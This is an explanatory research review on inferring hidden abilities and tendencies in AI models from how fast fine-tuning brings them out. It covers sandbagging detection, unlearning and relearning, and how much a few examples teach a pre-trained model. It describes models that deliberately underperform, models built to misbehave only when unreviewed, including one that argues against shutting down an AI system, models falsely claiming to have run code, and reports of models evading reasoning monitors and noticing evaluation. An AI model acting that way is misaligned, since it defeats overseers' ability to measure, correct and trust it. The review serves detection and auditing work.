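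With a threshold of 15 points, training flags all five cases of sandbagging and 2 of the 12 results for Baobab, Maple and Yew, so a flag multiplies the odds of sandbagging by about 6. If one model in 20 were sandbagging on a given task, then by Bayes' rule a flag would raise the probability from 5 percent to about 24 percent, and most flags would still be false alarms. These counts are too small for a reliable estimate, and the builders chose the tasks to cause trouble, but they show how much a few harmless gains can weaken the test.

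### Why restoring performance is easier than detecting concealment

For an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do, any gain improves the estimate. If Baobab improves by 10 points on science questions, the first test underestimated it. But an evaluator who wants to know whether Baobab was sandbagging has to explain the gain, and innocent explanations are common.

Fast learning is evidence that an ability was latent, but an ability can be latent for reasons other than sandbagging. Oak failed many of the hacking puzzles because the builders had trained it to write commands in the wrong format. Maple also wrote faulty commands when it played tic-tac-toe, though nobody had trained it to. When the investigators put an example game in Maple's prompt, its score rose from 5 to 48 percent, partly because it made fewer of these mistakes. A demonstration with correct commands can help either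 model, so the size of the improvement is only weak evidence of why the model was getting them wrong.

Improvement on other tasks doesn't reliably show which models are sandbagging either. Training Cedar on one science solution raised its hacking score by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41, which suggests that it could already do both. But a coding demonstration also raised the harmless reference model's reasoning score by 10 points, as much as a reasoning demonstration did. And Oak, which sandbagged on only one kind of task, barely improved on hacking after training on anything else.

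A better control would be the model that the builders started from. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct gained at most 6 points on any task, so Cedar's gains of 17 to 41 points and Oak's gain of 36 stand out. The same comparison might also have cleared Baobab and Maple on tic-tac-toe, since their originals played just as badly and could presumably have copied the demonstration equally well. Similarly, the researchers found that prompts helped identify the sandbagging models only when they compared each model with its original. However, the rules barred the investigators from identifying the originals, and a real auditor would rarely have an equally capable copy known to be harmless.

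The researchers therefore recommend that developers fine-tune on demonstrations of the test itself to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. They still want better detection, because a developer who discovers that a model is deliberately underperforming learns something important about it beyond its true score. Their advice also depends on good demonstrations, and even these may not be enough, as the circuit-broken models that resisted fine-tuning show.

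### Limiting what training can change

Making learning harder can make learning speed more informative. In *Poser*, Clymer, Juang and Field (2024) tried an early version of this on models with a hidden tendency rather than a hidden ability. They fine-tuned 36 copies of LLaMA-13B to choose between a harmless and a harmful action in role-play scenarios. Half always chose the harmless action, and the other half chose the harmful one when they were unlikely to be caught, for example because monitoring had failed.

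Clymer and colleagues paired each harmless model with each deceptive one, which gave 324 pairs. They trained both models in each pair to choose harmful actions in scenarios where both had behaved well, and guessed that the deceptive model was the one that did this better by the fourth training step. The guess was right for 90 percent of the pairs when they trained a small LoRA on a single layer, but for only 63 percent when they trained every weight. Random guessing would be right half the time, and comparing how confident the models were in their answers was right 64 percent of the time.

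The task was easier than a real audit in one respect, because exactly one model in each pair was deceptive. An investigator with a single model would have to decide how fast it must learn before its speed suggests deception. The 324 pairs came from only 36 models, so they are not 324 independent tests.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, develop the idea into a general procedure:

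1. Collect a few hundred examples in which a model openly shows the behaviour of interest.
2. Choose a random fraction of the trainable weights, such as 5 percent, and fine-tune only those, usually for 100 steps.
3. Every few steps, have another language model score how strongly the trained model shows the behaviour on new prompts.
4. Repeat this with other fractions, including all of the trainable weights.
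5. Repeat the whole process with a control.

Some behaviours are harder to learn than others, so they divide the score by the one the model gets when all of its trainable weights change:

R = score after training a fraction p of the weights ÷ score after training all of them

If a model scores 32 out of 100 after training 5 percent of the weights and 50 after training all of them, R is 0.64. R should be higher for a behaviour the model already had a hidden tendency towards.

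They use two kinds of control. A control model is of similar size and, as far as anyone knows, lacks the tendency. A control dataset demonstrates a different behaviour that the tested model is not known to have. With control datasets, an auditor doesn't need a second model, which the investigators in the auditing game could have used, but has to find behaviours that would otherwise be equally easy to learn.

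#### Why training every weight erases the difference

A few hundred blatant examples are enough to teach a model almost any simple behaviour if all its weights can change. The model with the tendency and the control then both end up showing the behaviour, so their final scores are little help in telling which one had the tendency before training. If too few weights can change, neither model learns anything. The two models differ when the number of trainable weights is in between, because training can then strengthen an existing tendency but can't create a new one.

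R equals 1 at 100 percent by definition, so it can't show the difference there. Comparing models after full training requires the raw scores.

Why the fraction of weights matters so much is less clear. Storage is unlikely to be the limit, since even 5 percent of a LoRA for a large model is typically millions of weights, more than enough to store a rule such as "answer in Greek". Training fewer weights at the same learning rate changes the model less at each step, so restricting the weights may work mainly by slowing training. Kane and colleagues report that models without a tendency need either more steps or more trainable weights to learn it, which fits this explanation. If it is right, a lower learning rate might have the same effect. Stopping early is apparently not enough by itself, since Clymer and colleagues looked at the fourth step and still did little better than chance when they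 trained every weight.

### Planted tendencies

Kane and colleagues first tested the procedure on five matched pairs of models, all made from Qwen3-8B. One model in each pair behaved badly only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers. Depending on the pair, it would:

- agree with flawed reasoning
- leave out an obvious danger
- do only part of a task
- argue against shutting down an AI system
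- recommend a tempting short-term choice over a better long-term one

The other model behaved well whatever its instructions said about review. Ten attempts to draw out the behaviour with unusual prompts did not distinguish the two models.

The researchers then fine-tuned both models in each pair on 450 examples of the bad behaviour, without the instructions that triggered it. When 5 percent of the weights were trainable, the model with the hidden tendency showed the behaviour more strongly than its control in all five pairs. For most behaviours, the difference was largest when 3 to 10 percent of the weights were trainable, but for leaving tasks unfinished it was largest at 10 to 50 percent.

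The researchers used about 7,200 examples to plant the hidden tendency in each model but trained each control on only about 3,600, and the extra training might have affected how fast the models learned later. A second experiment largely answers this concern by comparing the five models with hidden tendencies to one another. Each trained on all five sets of bad examples. Four of them learned their own behaviour nearly as well with 5 percent of the weights as with all the weights, but did not learn the other behaviours nearly as well with 5 percent. None of the five easily learned to leave tasks unfinished, including the one that already had that tendency.

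In these experiments, the training examples matched the hidden behaviour exactly, which an auditor could rarely arrange. Kane and colleagues therefore also tested seven models from AuditBench, a collection of models that other researchers had trained to have particular behaviours and not to admit to them. The training examples for these models were related to the planted behaviour but did not match it. For a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the examples showed an assistant dismissing safety checks and urging rapid deployment. For one that withheld help that might harm animals, they showed an assistant replacing the meat in people's menus.

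All seven models learned the related behaviour more readily than Qwen3-14B, the model AuditBench's developers made them from. The difference was clearest when 10 to 20 percent of the LoRA weights were trainable.

Seven out of seven can't be read as a detection rate, however, because Kane and colleagues started with 13 models and excluded six in advance for not showing their planted behaviour clearly or often enough. The six included one meant to favour Russian interests subtly and one meant to promote itself. An auditor can't exclude the subtle cases, and may care about them most. The control is also weaker than in the five pairs, because Qwen3-14B had none of the extra training that AuditBench's developers gave the other models. Training each AuditBench model on the examples meant for the others would show whether the effect was specific to the planted behaviour.

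### Tendencies that nobody planted

Kane and colleagues also looked at two models with tendencies that arose in ordinary training. Google's Gemma3-27b-it tends to write as if in emotional distress after several rounds of a difficult conversation. They fine-tuned it on 450 distressed answers to puzzles, and did the same with Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, which don't have this tendency. Gemma needed fewer trainable weights than the other two models to learn to write this way. They then trained Gemma on two control datasets, one with answers in Greek and one with references to birds in almost every sentence. It learned these habits much more slowly than it learned to express distress.

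The paper gives two figures for how much of the LoRA has to change before Gemma is about as distressed as after full training. The figure is 15 to 25 percent in the comparison with other models and 5 percent, where R is 0.89, in the comparison with Greek and birds.

The raw scores from the second comparison suggest that 5 percent is too optimistic. Gemma scored 15 out of 100 for distress before any training, 35 after training 5 percent of the LoRA weights, and between 42 and 51 after training 10 to 25 percent. With all the weights trainable, its score reached 61 after 20 steps, then fell to 39 by the end. R is so high at 5 percent because the formula divides 35 by the final score of 39. If it divided by the peak of 61, R would be 0.57. The formula also ignores the starting score, so Gemma would have had an R of 0.38 with no training.

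The behaviours differ even after allowing for these problems. When 5 percent of the weights had been trained, Gemma's distress score had risen by 20 points, while its scores for Greek and birds were still below 1. But because of these problems, R should appear alongside the raw scores, including the score before training.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a cleaner case. The research lab Transluce had already run an automated search for prompts that made this model misbehave. The search found prompts that made the model claim to have run code it had not run, but none that made it lash out at the user or recommend hard drugs, despite more than 900,000 attempts for each. Kane and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of each behaviour and compared the results with those of the search.

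| Share of LoRA weights trained | R for claiming to have run code | R for lashing out | R for recommending hard drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Share at which the behaviour first appeared, and R there | – | 0.24 at 10% | 0.11 at 15% |

Before training, the model scored at most 1 out of 100 on each of the three behaviours, so its starting scores can't have inflated R as Gemma's did. The result also agrees with the findings of a search that used an entirely different method.

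Explanations other than a hidden tendency are still possible. A false claim to have run some code looks much more like an ordinary helpful answer than an angry outburst does. The model's developers had probably also trained it not to insult people or recommend drugs, and fine-tuning would have to overcome that training. The examples also differed in source, since Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the false claims about code and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the other two sets. A fairer control would be a behaviour just as close to the model's normal style that its developers had not trained against, such as falsely claiming to have checked a calculation by hand. But it would be hard to show that the model had no tendency to do that.

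### From tendencies to abilities

All of these experiments that limit the trainable weights concern what a model tends to do, not what it can do. Qwen can surely write an angry message, and Gemma can surely write Greek. Kane and colleagues say explicitly that they are studying behaviours the models are already capable of but show at different rates. Their results therefore don't show that doing so would distinguish a model that can solve hacking puzzles from one that can't. They do suggest a complication for the rule of thumb. Among behaviours that a model is equally able to produce, it may learn some much faster because it was already inclined towards them.

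Kane and colleagues also do not measure how often the procedure misses a hidden tendency or wrongly reports one. The fraction of weights that gave the clearest difference varied between experiments, and an auditor who doesn't know the answer in advance can't tell which fraction to use. Trying many fractions and reporting the largest gap would produce more false alarms. Unlike the builders in the auditing game, Kane and colleagues did not design their controls to be misleading. A similar game would test the method well if it included harmless models with unusual habits and required investigators to choose the fraction before seeing any results.

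The method is attractive partly because it doesn't rely on what a model writes about its own reasoning. OpenAI found that models of the same class as its GPT-6 Astra could evade monitors of their written reasoning, mostly when instructed to in tests. The news site Transformer reports that Astra mentioned much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol that it was being evaluated, which makes its good behaviour in ordinary tests harder to interpret.

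## Relearning after an ability has been removed

Developers sometimes train a model to lose something it has learned, such as details of dangerous biology or a person's private data. Researchers call this unlearning. Afterwards the model usually does badly on questions about the subject, but it may still have the knowledge.

Learning speed can help show whether unlearning removed a model's knowledge. If it did, the model should need as much training to relearn the knowledge as a model that never had it. If it needs much less, something survived the unlearning. Evaluators can be sure that the model once had the knowledge, which they usually can't be when testing for an ability. But unlike a password-locked model, an unlearned model has no password that would prove the knowledge is still there, so the test depends entirely on the comparison with a model that lacks it.

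### Savings

The same reasoning is much older in the study of human memory. In 1885 the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described how people relearn material they seem to have forgotten in less time than it first took them. Psychologists call the difference savings and usually state it as a percentage:

savings = (effort to learn the first time − effort to relearn) ÷ effort to learn the first time

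If someone needs 20 readings to memorise a list and 12 to relearn it a year later, the savings are 40 percent, even if they couldn't recall any items before relearning it.

Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, tested whether speech recognition models show savings, meaning that they relearn a lost language faster than they would learn a new one. The idea came from people adopted into foreign families as small children, who don't remember their first language but relearn its sounds unusually fast. In one experiment, they trained models to transcribe German, then switched them abruptly to French until they processed German speech hardly better than chance. When retrained on German, these models reached the target accuracy in 14.3 percent fewer steps than models that had previously learned only French.

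Plantinga and colleagues also tested models that had started with English before French, to see whether learning any earlier language would help. The models that had started with German needed 12.8 percent fewer steps than those that had started with English. Starting with English therefore saved only about 2 percent, and nearly all of the savings came from having learned German first.

The model retained much less than a knowledge of German. The traces were mostly in the network's earliest layers, which process raw patterns of sound. The relearning advantage shrank most when the researchers replaced those layers with layers from a French-only model. Faster relearning therefore shows that some effect of the earlier training remains, but that effect may be much less than the ability itself.

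### The retrained reference

Ebbinghaus could compare learners with their own first attempt. A language model learns most subjects in scattered pieces throughout pre-training, so there is no first attempt to measure, and researchers compare the model with another one instead.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-NTK*, measured relearning time in image classifiers that had to forget one of ten kinds of picture. Relearning time was the number of passes over the forgotten pictures that a model needed to bring its training loss below 0.05. In one test, a model unlearned with their method needed 4.0 passes and a model trained only on the other nine kinds needed 4.8, so by this measure little of the forgotten ability had survived.

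The second model is a retrained reference, a model trained from scratch in the same way but without the data in question. It is the best control for the absence of the ability because neither size nor general training can explain much of the difference between it and the unlearned model.

The words "from the start" matter because, if the reference already has some of the ability, a model can relearn as slowly as the reference and still have kept much of it. Li and colleagues began all their models from networks already trained to recognise other pictures, and repeated only the later stage of training for the reference. They warn that the earlier stage may have taught the networks something about the forgotten class.

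For a large language model, each subject to be removed would need its own expensive reference model, and someone would have to find every relevant document. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that standard unlearning methods need labels for less than 0.01 percent of the pre-training data, while filtering and retraining requires labels for all of it. Mandal and Gottwald (2025) left out the reference model in *UNO* because training one would have been too expensive, even for an image generator with 675 million weights.

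They did train references, models never trained on the forgotten images, for two smaller image generators. One generated MNIST handwritten digits, and they made it forget the digit 1. The other generated CelebA faces, and they made it forget men's faces. They then fine-tuned each unlearned model on 20 of the forgotten images for 50 steps, measured how much the share of such images in its output rose, and divided this by the rise in the reference. A ratio of 1 means that the unlearned model gained exactly as much as the reference.

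The ratios for four unlearning methods were between 1.33 and 1.53 on faces, so none of the four had removed everything it was meant to remove. On digits, their ratios were between 0.26 and 0.29. Mandal and Gottwald conclude that only the digit model had forgotten, and that the success of unlearning depends heavily on the dataset. Each ratio comes from a single run and 128 generated images, so the small differences between methods mean little.

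However, removal alone does not explain the digit results. A model with no trace of the digit 1 left should score 1, like the reference. These models regained less than a third as much as the reference, so the unlearning must have made the digit harder to learn.

### Same answers, different speeds

Lee and colleagues tested whether relearning speed reveals anything about a model that its answers don't. They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model, the reference, on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the reference's predictions in both languages until the two models behaved almost identically.

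Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps. The bilingual model learned it much faster than the reference at every learning rate they tried. They also trained a new network with random weights to copy the reference in the same way, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the reference did. Although the two copies gave the same answers, only the one that started from the bilingual model's weights had kept something useful for Korean.

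The bilingual model had also trained on twice as much text as the reference, which might have made it a faster learner in general. A second experiment, in which the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, gave the same result. Extra text can't explain that result, because the reference received additional English in place of the missing arithmetic.

Lee and colleagues propose distillation, which trains a new network to copy another, as a way to make unlearning last. They first used ordinary methods to make a network unlearn Korean, then distilled it into a network with random weights. In some cases, the new network relearned Korean nearly as slowly as the retrained reference. Starting instead from a partly randomised copy of the old weights gave almost the same resistance to relearning with 60 to 80 percent of the computing. Either procedure might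 also provide a rough substitute for a reference when nobody can label all the training data, but it would still require much of the computing of a full training run.

### How slowly models learn what they never knew

The password-lock experiments could not show how models learn an ability they lack. Models pre-trained on filtered text provide some of the missing evidence, at least for factual knowledge.

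O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pre-trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text from which they had removed certain biology. The models resisted relearning through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. This was more than ten times as much as models whose safeguards came after pre-training could withstand. (Some of those safeguards also failed after training on unrelated text, which is a different kind of evidence, because that text cannot have taught the biology.)

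In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed biology in several ways. They then measured how much fine-tuning on biology each model needed for its loss to match that of a model trained on everything. RMU, the unlearning method in the first row, scrambles a model's internal activity on unwanted text and is meant to leave its activity on other text unchanged.

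| How the model lost biology | Fine-tuning tokens needed to catch up, millions |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 13 |
| Training without biology articles | 85 |
| Training without biology, medicine, chemistry or environment articles | 92 |
| Confining biology to certain weights during training, then deleting them | 92 |

The unlearned model needed less than a sixth as much text as the second model to catch up, so it had probably kept most of its knowledge of biology. The model in the last row was trained on biology, and then the weights meant to store that knowledge were removed. It relearned no faster than the filtered models, as it should if the knowledge was really gone.

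*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports a much smaller gap for models with 1.8 billion weights. A model trained without the relevant documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens as a model unlearned with RMU, but one trained without the relevant words wherever they appeared needed 13 times as many. The conclusion therefore depends on which filtered model is used for comparison. Removing whole documents leaves passing mentions in the rest of the text, so the document-filtered model had probably already learned something about the subject.

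### When unlearning makes learning harder

A model that relearns slowly may have lost the ability, or the unlearning may have damaged its capacity to learn. Li and colleagues tested an older method that raises the model's loss on the forgotten pictures. In the same test as before, the resulting model needed 77.2 passes to relearn them, 16 times as many as the reference. But its accuracy on the nine kinds of picture it was supposed to keep had fallen to 14 percent, compared with 85 percent for the reference. Mandal and Gottwald found similar damage with a similar method on digits. Its recovery ratio was 0.000, the best possible score for resistance, but its images were unrecognisable.

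In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a subtler case in which the models kept the knowledge. They trained small models on an artificial language with four levels of grammar, from rules about neighbouring symbols to rules about how the two halves of a sequence fit together. They then fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only half of the rules. The models soon stopped using the other half of the rules in their output, but they still understood those rules when they appeared in a prompt.

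Luo and colleagues then trained a model on the full language again. It relearned the suppressed rules at the three higher levels faster than an untrained network learned them, but it relearned the lowest-level rules more slowly, even though it still represented them internally. An untrained network learns these simple rules in very few steps, while the fine-tuned model first has to undo its suppression. Relearning also took longer the more the model had been trained to avoid the rules, and this slowdown began before its internal representation of them started to fade.

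This comparison used only one run, with an untrained network as the control. A model trained only on the permitted rules would have been a better control. Still, the comparison suggests that relearning time is least trustworthy for abilities that are easy to learn, because undoing the suppression can then take longer than learning the ability from scratch.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) deliberately produced the largest effect of this kind, to make published models harder to misuse. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and pre-trained models on web text after removing the most medical documents. For some of these models, they also interrupted pre-training every 50 steps to raise the loss on some of the removed documents. The table shows how many tokens of medical research text each model then needed to match the loss of a model trained on unfiltered text.

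| Weights in the model | Filtered text only, millions of tokens | Filtered text, then RMU | Filtered text with suppression during pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The largest suppressed model needed about 20 times as much text to catch up as the filtered model, which had only been trained without the documents, while the suppressed model's loss on general text hardly changed. Part of the difference may come from real ignorance, since the filtered model could have learned more medicine from the remaining text than the suppressed model did. But the RMU models did about as badly on medical questions before fine-tuning and caught up far sooner, so a poor start can't explain a factor of 20.

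If unlearning also makes a subject harder to relearn, it could completely hide surviving knowledge. For example, a reference model might need 100,000 tokens to learn a subject, while an unlearned model retains enough knowledge to need only 10,000. If unlearning also made learning the subject 20 times slower, the unlearned model would need 200,000 tokens, and a researcher would conclude that no knowledge had survived. Even if both models needed the same number of tokens, the benefit of surviving knowledge and the slowdown could both be large and cancel out.

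This is a particular danger when developers try to make relearning as slow as possible. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, add up a model's excess error over the course of relearning:

delay = sum over steps t = 0 to K of (error at step t − error of a fully trained model)

This measure is close to the surplus description length that Whitney and colleagues used, except that it counts training steps on the forgotten data instead of new examples. Under simplifying assumptions, Tran and Woo prove that the delay is at most the product of how far the model's loss starts above its minimum and how poorly the shape of the loss suits gradient descent. Neither factor directly measures the model's knowledge. To produce a long delay, their unlearning method raises the loss on the forgotten data and mixes random noise into the weights, while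 training on the other data to preserve performance there. The noise may well destroy knowledge, but a long delay can't confirm this because the method was designed to produce one.

### When related knowledge makes learning easier

Fast relearning does not prove that the target ability survived, because related abilities can also speed up learning. A classifier that has lost the category "leopard" may still recognize tigers well, and a few pictures could be enough to teach it leopards again. In this case, a reference model retrained without leopards will also learn them quickly, so researchers should compare how fast the two models learn.

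Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, test image classifiers without any real pictures. They generate random points in the space of the network's internal features and retrain only its final layer. They score how well the forgotten class comes back and how well the others hold up, then subtract the score of a matched reference. Several unlearning methods left classes substantially recoverable, but only some of these methods scored above the reference. For the rest, general features that the network had learned from other classes could account for the recovery.

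In Shilov and colleagues' table, the model that had missed medicine, chemistry and environment articles as well as biology needed 92 million tokens, only 8 percent more than the model that had missed biology alone. Knowing neighbouring subjects therefore seems to help only a little. The advantage from English in the speech models was similarly small. Related knowledge would probably help more with a skill such as division, which builds directly on multiplication and subtraction.

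The form of the retraining data also affects how quickly a model relearns. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that text with a similar sentence structure to the forgotten text speeds up recovery more than text on the same topic, so the unlearned model and the reference should train on identical examples. Form may also explain why the filtered models in Glarou and Jaggi's table needed only about 100,000 tokens, while Shilov and colleagues' needed 85 million. Medical research papers differ in style from the educational web pages that Glarou and Jaggi's models had been trained on, and a model can lower its loss considerably by learning the new style. Shilov and colleagues' filtered models had already learned the style of Wikipedia articles and had to learn the biology.

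### Checking against other material

Invented tasks, suggested earlier to correct for larger models' faster learning, can also show whether unlearning has slowed a model's learning in general. Suppose the reference and the unlearned model both need 1,000 examples to learn the removed subject, but on an invented subject the reference needs 200 and the unlearned model needs 800. The unlearned model is four times slower in general, so if it had completely lost the removed subject, it should have needed about 4,000 examples to relearn it. Since it needed only 1,000, the result suggests that it retained some knowledge of the subject.

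Repeating the check on a similar subject that neither model has studied would help show whether related knowledge explains the faster relearning. If the unlearned model learns only the removed subject faster than the reference does, a general advantage in that field is an unlikely explanation.

Neither check would catch an obstacle that affects only the target. In Glarou and Jaggi's models the damage was concentrated on medicine, so a test on, say, astronomy might look perfectly normal. (Good performance on general text doesn't settle the matter either, because a model can keep what it knows about other subjects and still learn new ones slowly.)

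Researchers can reduce other errors by tuning the relearning separately for each model. Lee and colleagues tried several learning rates and used the fastest recovery, and Glarou and Jaggi chose the settings that needed the fewest tokens for each model. Comparisons are also fairer between models that do equally well on the material they were meant to keep. Requiring this would have excluded the classifier that needed 77 passes.

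*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that the loss of RMU models drops steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning begins, while the loss of filtered models falls gradually. The steep drop shows only that the suppression is wearing off, because Glarou and Jaggi also saw one when they applied RMU to models that had never seen the main medical documents. The loss of those models then approached the curve of the reference models, which had also missed the documents but had not undergone RMU. A curve that kept falling and passed below the reference curve would be evidence that knowledge had survived.

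## What a few examples do to ordinary pre-trained models

When researchers lock an ability away or train a model to lose one, they know which ability fine-tuning could recover, but nobody knows this about an ordinary pre-trained model. The claim that fine-tuning only elicited what such a model already had usually rests on a large improvement from a small dataset, and only sometimes on a comparison with another model.

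### A thousand good answers

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the best-known version of the claim in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-weight LLaMA on 1,000 prompts with good answers, taking 750 of these from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and writing most of the others themselves. They made the prompts as varied as they could but kept the answers in one style. On 300 new prompts, crowd workers judged the model's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43 percent of the time, and they tended to prefer its answers to those of a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

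Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. They reasoned that, if so, a small set of examples should be enough for the later training. This reverses the rule of thumb by predicting fast learning from latent ability. Their success with 1,000 examples supports the hypothesis only if a model without the knowledge would have done worse after training on the same examples, and they did not train such a model.

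Some of the better evidence comes from conversation. None of the 1,000 examples was a dialogue, yet 45 percent of the model's replies in test conversations were excellent. Adding 30 conversations to the training data raised this to 76 percent and cut failures from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Thirty conversations can't have taught the model much about the topics people raised, and the 45 percent shows directly that it could already converse without them.

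The paper's weak point is how it measured quality. People who choose between two answers respond to tone, length and layout, which are what fine-tuning teaches according to the hypothesis. *MetaAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the paper misleading and objected to its reliance on preferences instead of standard benchmarks. The same problem affects another finding, that ChatGPT's ratings of a smaller model stopped improving even when its training set grew sixteenfold. Those ratings were for helpfulness, so accuracy might still have been rising after they levelled off.

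Other researchers supported the hypothesis without fine-tuning any models. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* reports that a base model behaves much like a finished assistant when its prompt contains as few as three fixed examples. By Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, the base model already had the ability, since three examples are a reasonable prompt. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* reports that base models given examples and some hints about content wrote replies as similar to those of fine-tuned models as the fine-tuned models' replies were to one another. But a hint about what the answer should contain may supply part of the answer, so this result is weaker evidence about what the base model knew.

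### Style settles early, accuracy keeps rising

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, repeated the test on tasks with right and wrong answers. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, following instructions and combining several facts. Accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

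P ∝ D^(1/b)

If b were 5, a hundred times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 2.5. This evidence suggests that a few examples do not saturate a model's performance on such tasks, although the hypothesis seemed to imply they would.

They also trained Llama-3-8B on the LIMA data and compared it with copies trained on 1,000 examples of the task itself. The LIMA copy solved 14.7 percent of the GSM8K school mathematics problems, and the copy trained on mathematics solved 46.5 percent. But when GPT-4o judged the same answers using LIMA's own judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84 percent of the time and the mathematics copy's less than 1 percent, so a preference test would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

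Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake to find out what the extra data improved. Formatting mistakes mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic mistakes kept falling up to the full 7,500. The researchers conclude that the hypothesis is at best an over-simplification, and that models can improve their reasoning during fine-tuning "or learn to apply it effectively".

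A curve that is still rising at 7,500 examples shows that 100 were not enough, but it does not show that the rest taught the model something it lacked. In the password-lock experiments, Mistral-7B needed a few hundred multiple-choice questions to recover knowledge it had all along. Raghavendra and colleagues also found a large gain without new information. They wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's pre-training data ended. The base model answered 8 percent of the direct questions correctly, and after fine-tuning on older questions that require several steps, it answered 32 percent. None of that training data covered the events, so the model must have been making better use of what it already had, or guessing better.

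Interconnects rejects the superficial alignment hypothesis because post-training changes far more than style, but still holds that most of what post-training brings out was already latent in the pre-trained model. It adds that the hardest part is telling when a skill is entirely new.

### How short a program is enough?

Much of this disagreement is about how good a performance has to be before it counts. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, build the level of performance into the definition. They ask for the length of the shortest program that reaches a score of at least δ on a task T when it has access to the model's weights θ:

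C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

The program may contain a prompt, trained weights or fine-tuning examples. If it contains examples, the model's own predictions compress them, as in the story of Alice and Bob, so the program's length is roughly the prequential code length plus a little code. The hypothesis is then that, for many complex tasks, a short program is enough to reach a high score.

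Before any adaptation, the three models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of 545 characters of plain text, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2 percent. A program of about 1.2 million bits raised it to 78.4 percent, and much longer ones added little. SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, reached its best score only with programs of about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of the model itself. The first part of the improvement takes a few hundred bytes and the last part can take millions of times more, so Zhou and colleagues and their critics may both have been right about different parts of the same curve.

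As a control, Vergara-Browne and colleagues started the Olmo3-7B architecture from random weights. No program they tried got it above 1.1 percent on GSM8K, compared with 67.6 percent from the pre-trained weights. The gap shows how much depends on pre-training, but a random network can't read the problems either. The program lengths they report are also only upper limits, because a shorter program might exist.

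They also found that models the developers had already post-trained needed only very short programs to reach their best scores. That post-training had included the GSM8K training problems, so although this result looks like the clearest case of elicitation, the developers may have taught the models part of what the short programs then elicited.

### Competition mathematics from a few hundred solutions

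In early 2025 several groups reported that training on very little data could turn an ordinary model into a strong reasoner. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 problems with long worked solutions by one of Google's Gemini models. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, fine-tuned the same model on 817 problems, with solutions from people and several models, including DeepSeek R1. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a much smaller model on a single problem. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on two tests, the 2024 AIME contest and MATH500, before and after training.

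| Study | Starting model | Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Other models trained on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 solutions | 26.7 → 50.0 | 84.0 → 92.6 | No weaker model |
| Ye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 817 solutions | 16.5 → 57.1 | 79.4 → 94.8 | Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, which ended at 10.0 and 60.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1 problem, by reinforcement learning | – | 36.0 → 73.6 | Three models, all of which improved |

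The same starting model has an AIME score of 16.5 in the first row and 26.7 in the second. Muennighoff and colleagues let the model answer each problem once, always choosing its most probable next token, while Ye and colleagues averaged over 16 attempts with some randomness. Because the methods differ and the contest has only 30 problems, differences of a few points mean little. The rise from 26.7 to 50.0 means the model solved 15 problems instead of 8.

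Muennighoff and colleagues varied the data rather than the model. They chose 1,000 problems from a pool of 59,000, excluding those that the model or a smaller version of it could already solve. Training on the whole pool gave 53.3 percent on AIME, one problem more than training on the selected 1,000. Training on 1,000 chosen at random gave 36.7 percent. The number of examples a model needs depends heavily on how they are chosen, and the figure of 1,000 doesn't include the work of selecting them.

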